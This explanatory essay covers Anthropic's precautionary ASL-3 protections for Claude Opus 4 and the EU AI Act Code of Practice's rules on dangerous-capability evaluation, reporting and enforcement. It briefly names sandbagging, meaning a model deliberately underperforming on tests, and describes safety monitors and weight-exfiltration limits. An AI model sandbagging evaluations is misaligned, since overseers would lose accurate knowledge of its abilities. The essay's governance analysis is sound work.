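Anthropic faced a decision of this kind when it released Claude Opus 4. Its small trial had suggested that the model helped people write better plans for acquiring a biological weapon, but the size of the effect was very uncertain. Under the company's policy, models received basic protections, called ASL-2. The policy required stricter protections, called ASL-3, for any model that reached a defined level of dangerous ability or that Anthropic had not yet shown to be far enough below that level.

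Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company applied the stricter protections to Opus 4 without having determined whether the model needed them. The policy's wording requires evidence that a model is safe without these protections, so an inconclusive test leads to more protection. Under a rule that required proof of danger, the same test would not add any.

The protections were narrow. Separate AI programs monitored conversations and blocked certain requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights, including a limit on how fast data could leave its systems. The weights are a very large file, so copying them under that limit would take a thief a long time. The programs required a moderate amount of extra computing and sometimes blocked legitimate questions.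 Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

This is a reasonable response to weak evidence because it imposes little burden and is easy to reverse. The precaution was not a mistake just because the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models later found a modest benefit to novices or none, any more than buying insurance is a mistake in a year without a fire. Other developers made similar choices in 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

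The weakness was that Anthropic set the threshold, ran the trial and interpreted the result. A less cautious company could have written a policy that treated the same result as reassuring. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force from April 2026 has a section on external review of the company's risk reports.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU has tried to make such decisions less dependent on one company's judgement. Its Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, and its safety chapter applies to the few that make the most advanced models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code, but Meta has not, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

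The chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, addresses weak elicitation. Evaluators must draw out at least as much of a model's ability as the relevant attackers could, and must reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. They also need enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and enough time, which the Code suggests is at least 20 working days for most tests.

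Evaluations must also be reproducible, but the official *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, defines this as getting consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. Such a rerun would have confirmed Meta's low hacking scores. Other provisions of the Code go further: they list varying a test's conditions as one way to show that its results are accurate, and call for evidence that the results hold outside the test.

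Developers must normally bring in qualified outside evaluators who don't depend on them financially. They may skip this step if the model is no riskier than one already judged safe, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. If they found nobody, they must allow for the extra uncertainty. The Code does not require outsiders to design new tests, so an outside evaluation could be the kind of confirmation that raises 31% only to 34%.

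Before releasing a model, a developer must judge its risk acceptable with a safety margin. The margin must account for uncertainties such as weak elicitation, improvements after the test and the past accuracy of similar assessments. Considering past accuracy is sensible, but replication projects have not yet measured how accurate dangerous-capability evaluations are. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must take steps such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it, and then reassess the risk.

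The Code sets a lower standard of proof for reporting an incident, which is a less burdensome step. Developers must report a serious incident once they suspect "with reasonable likelihood" that their model caused it, and reporting is not an admission of fault. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious security breach. The first report needs only basic facts, such as what happened and which model was involved, and a fuller account follows.

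The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It lists its powers in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. They include demanding access to a model for testing, fining a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and having a model withdrawn. The Commission prefers to start with technical discussions. Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

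Critics doubt that these powers reach the most important choices. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that developers still decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and needn't disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public classification that would make the choices visible without dictating them. The Code leaves developers similar discretion by requiring a safety margin without quantifying it. Two developers with identical test results could choose different margins, and only one might release its model.
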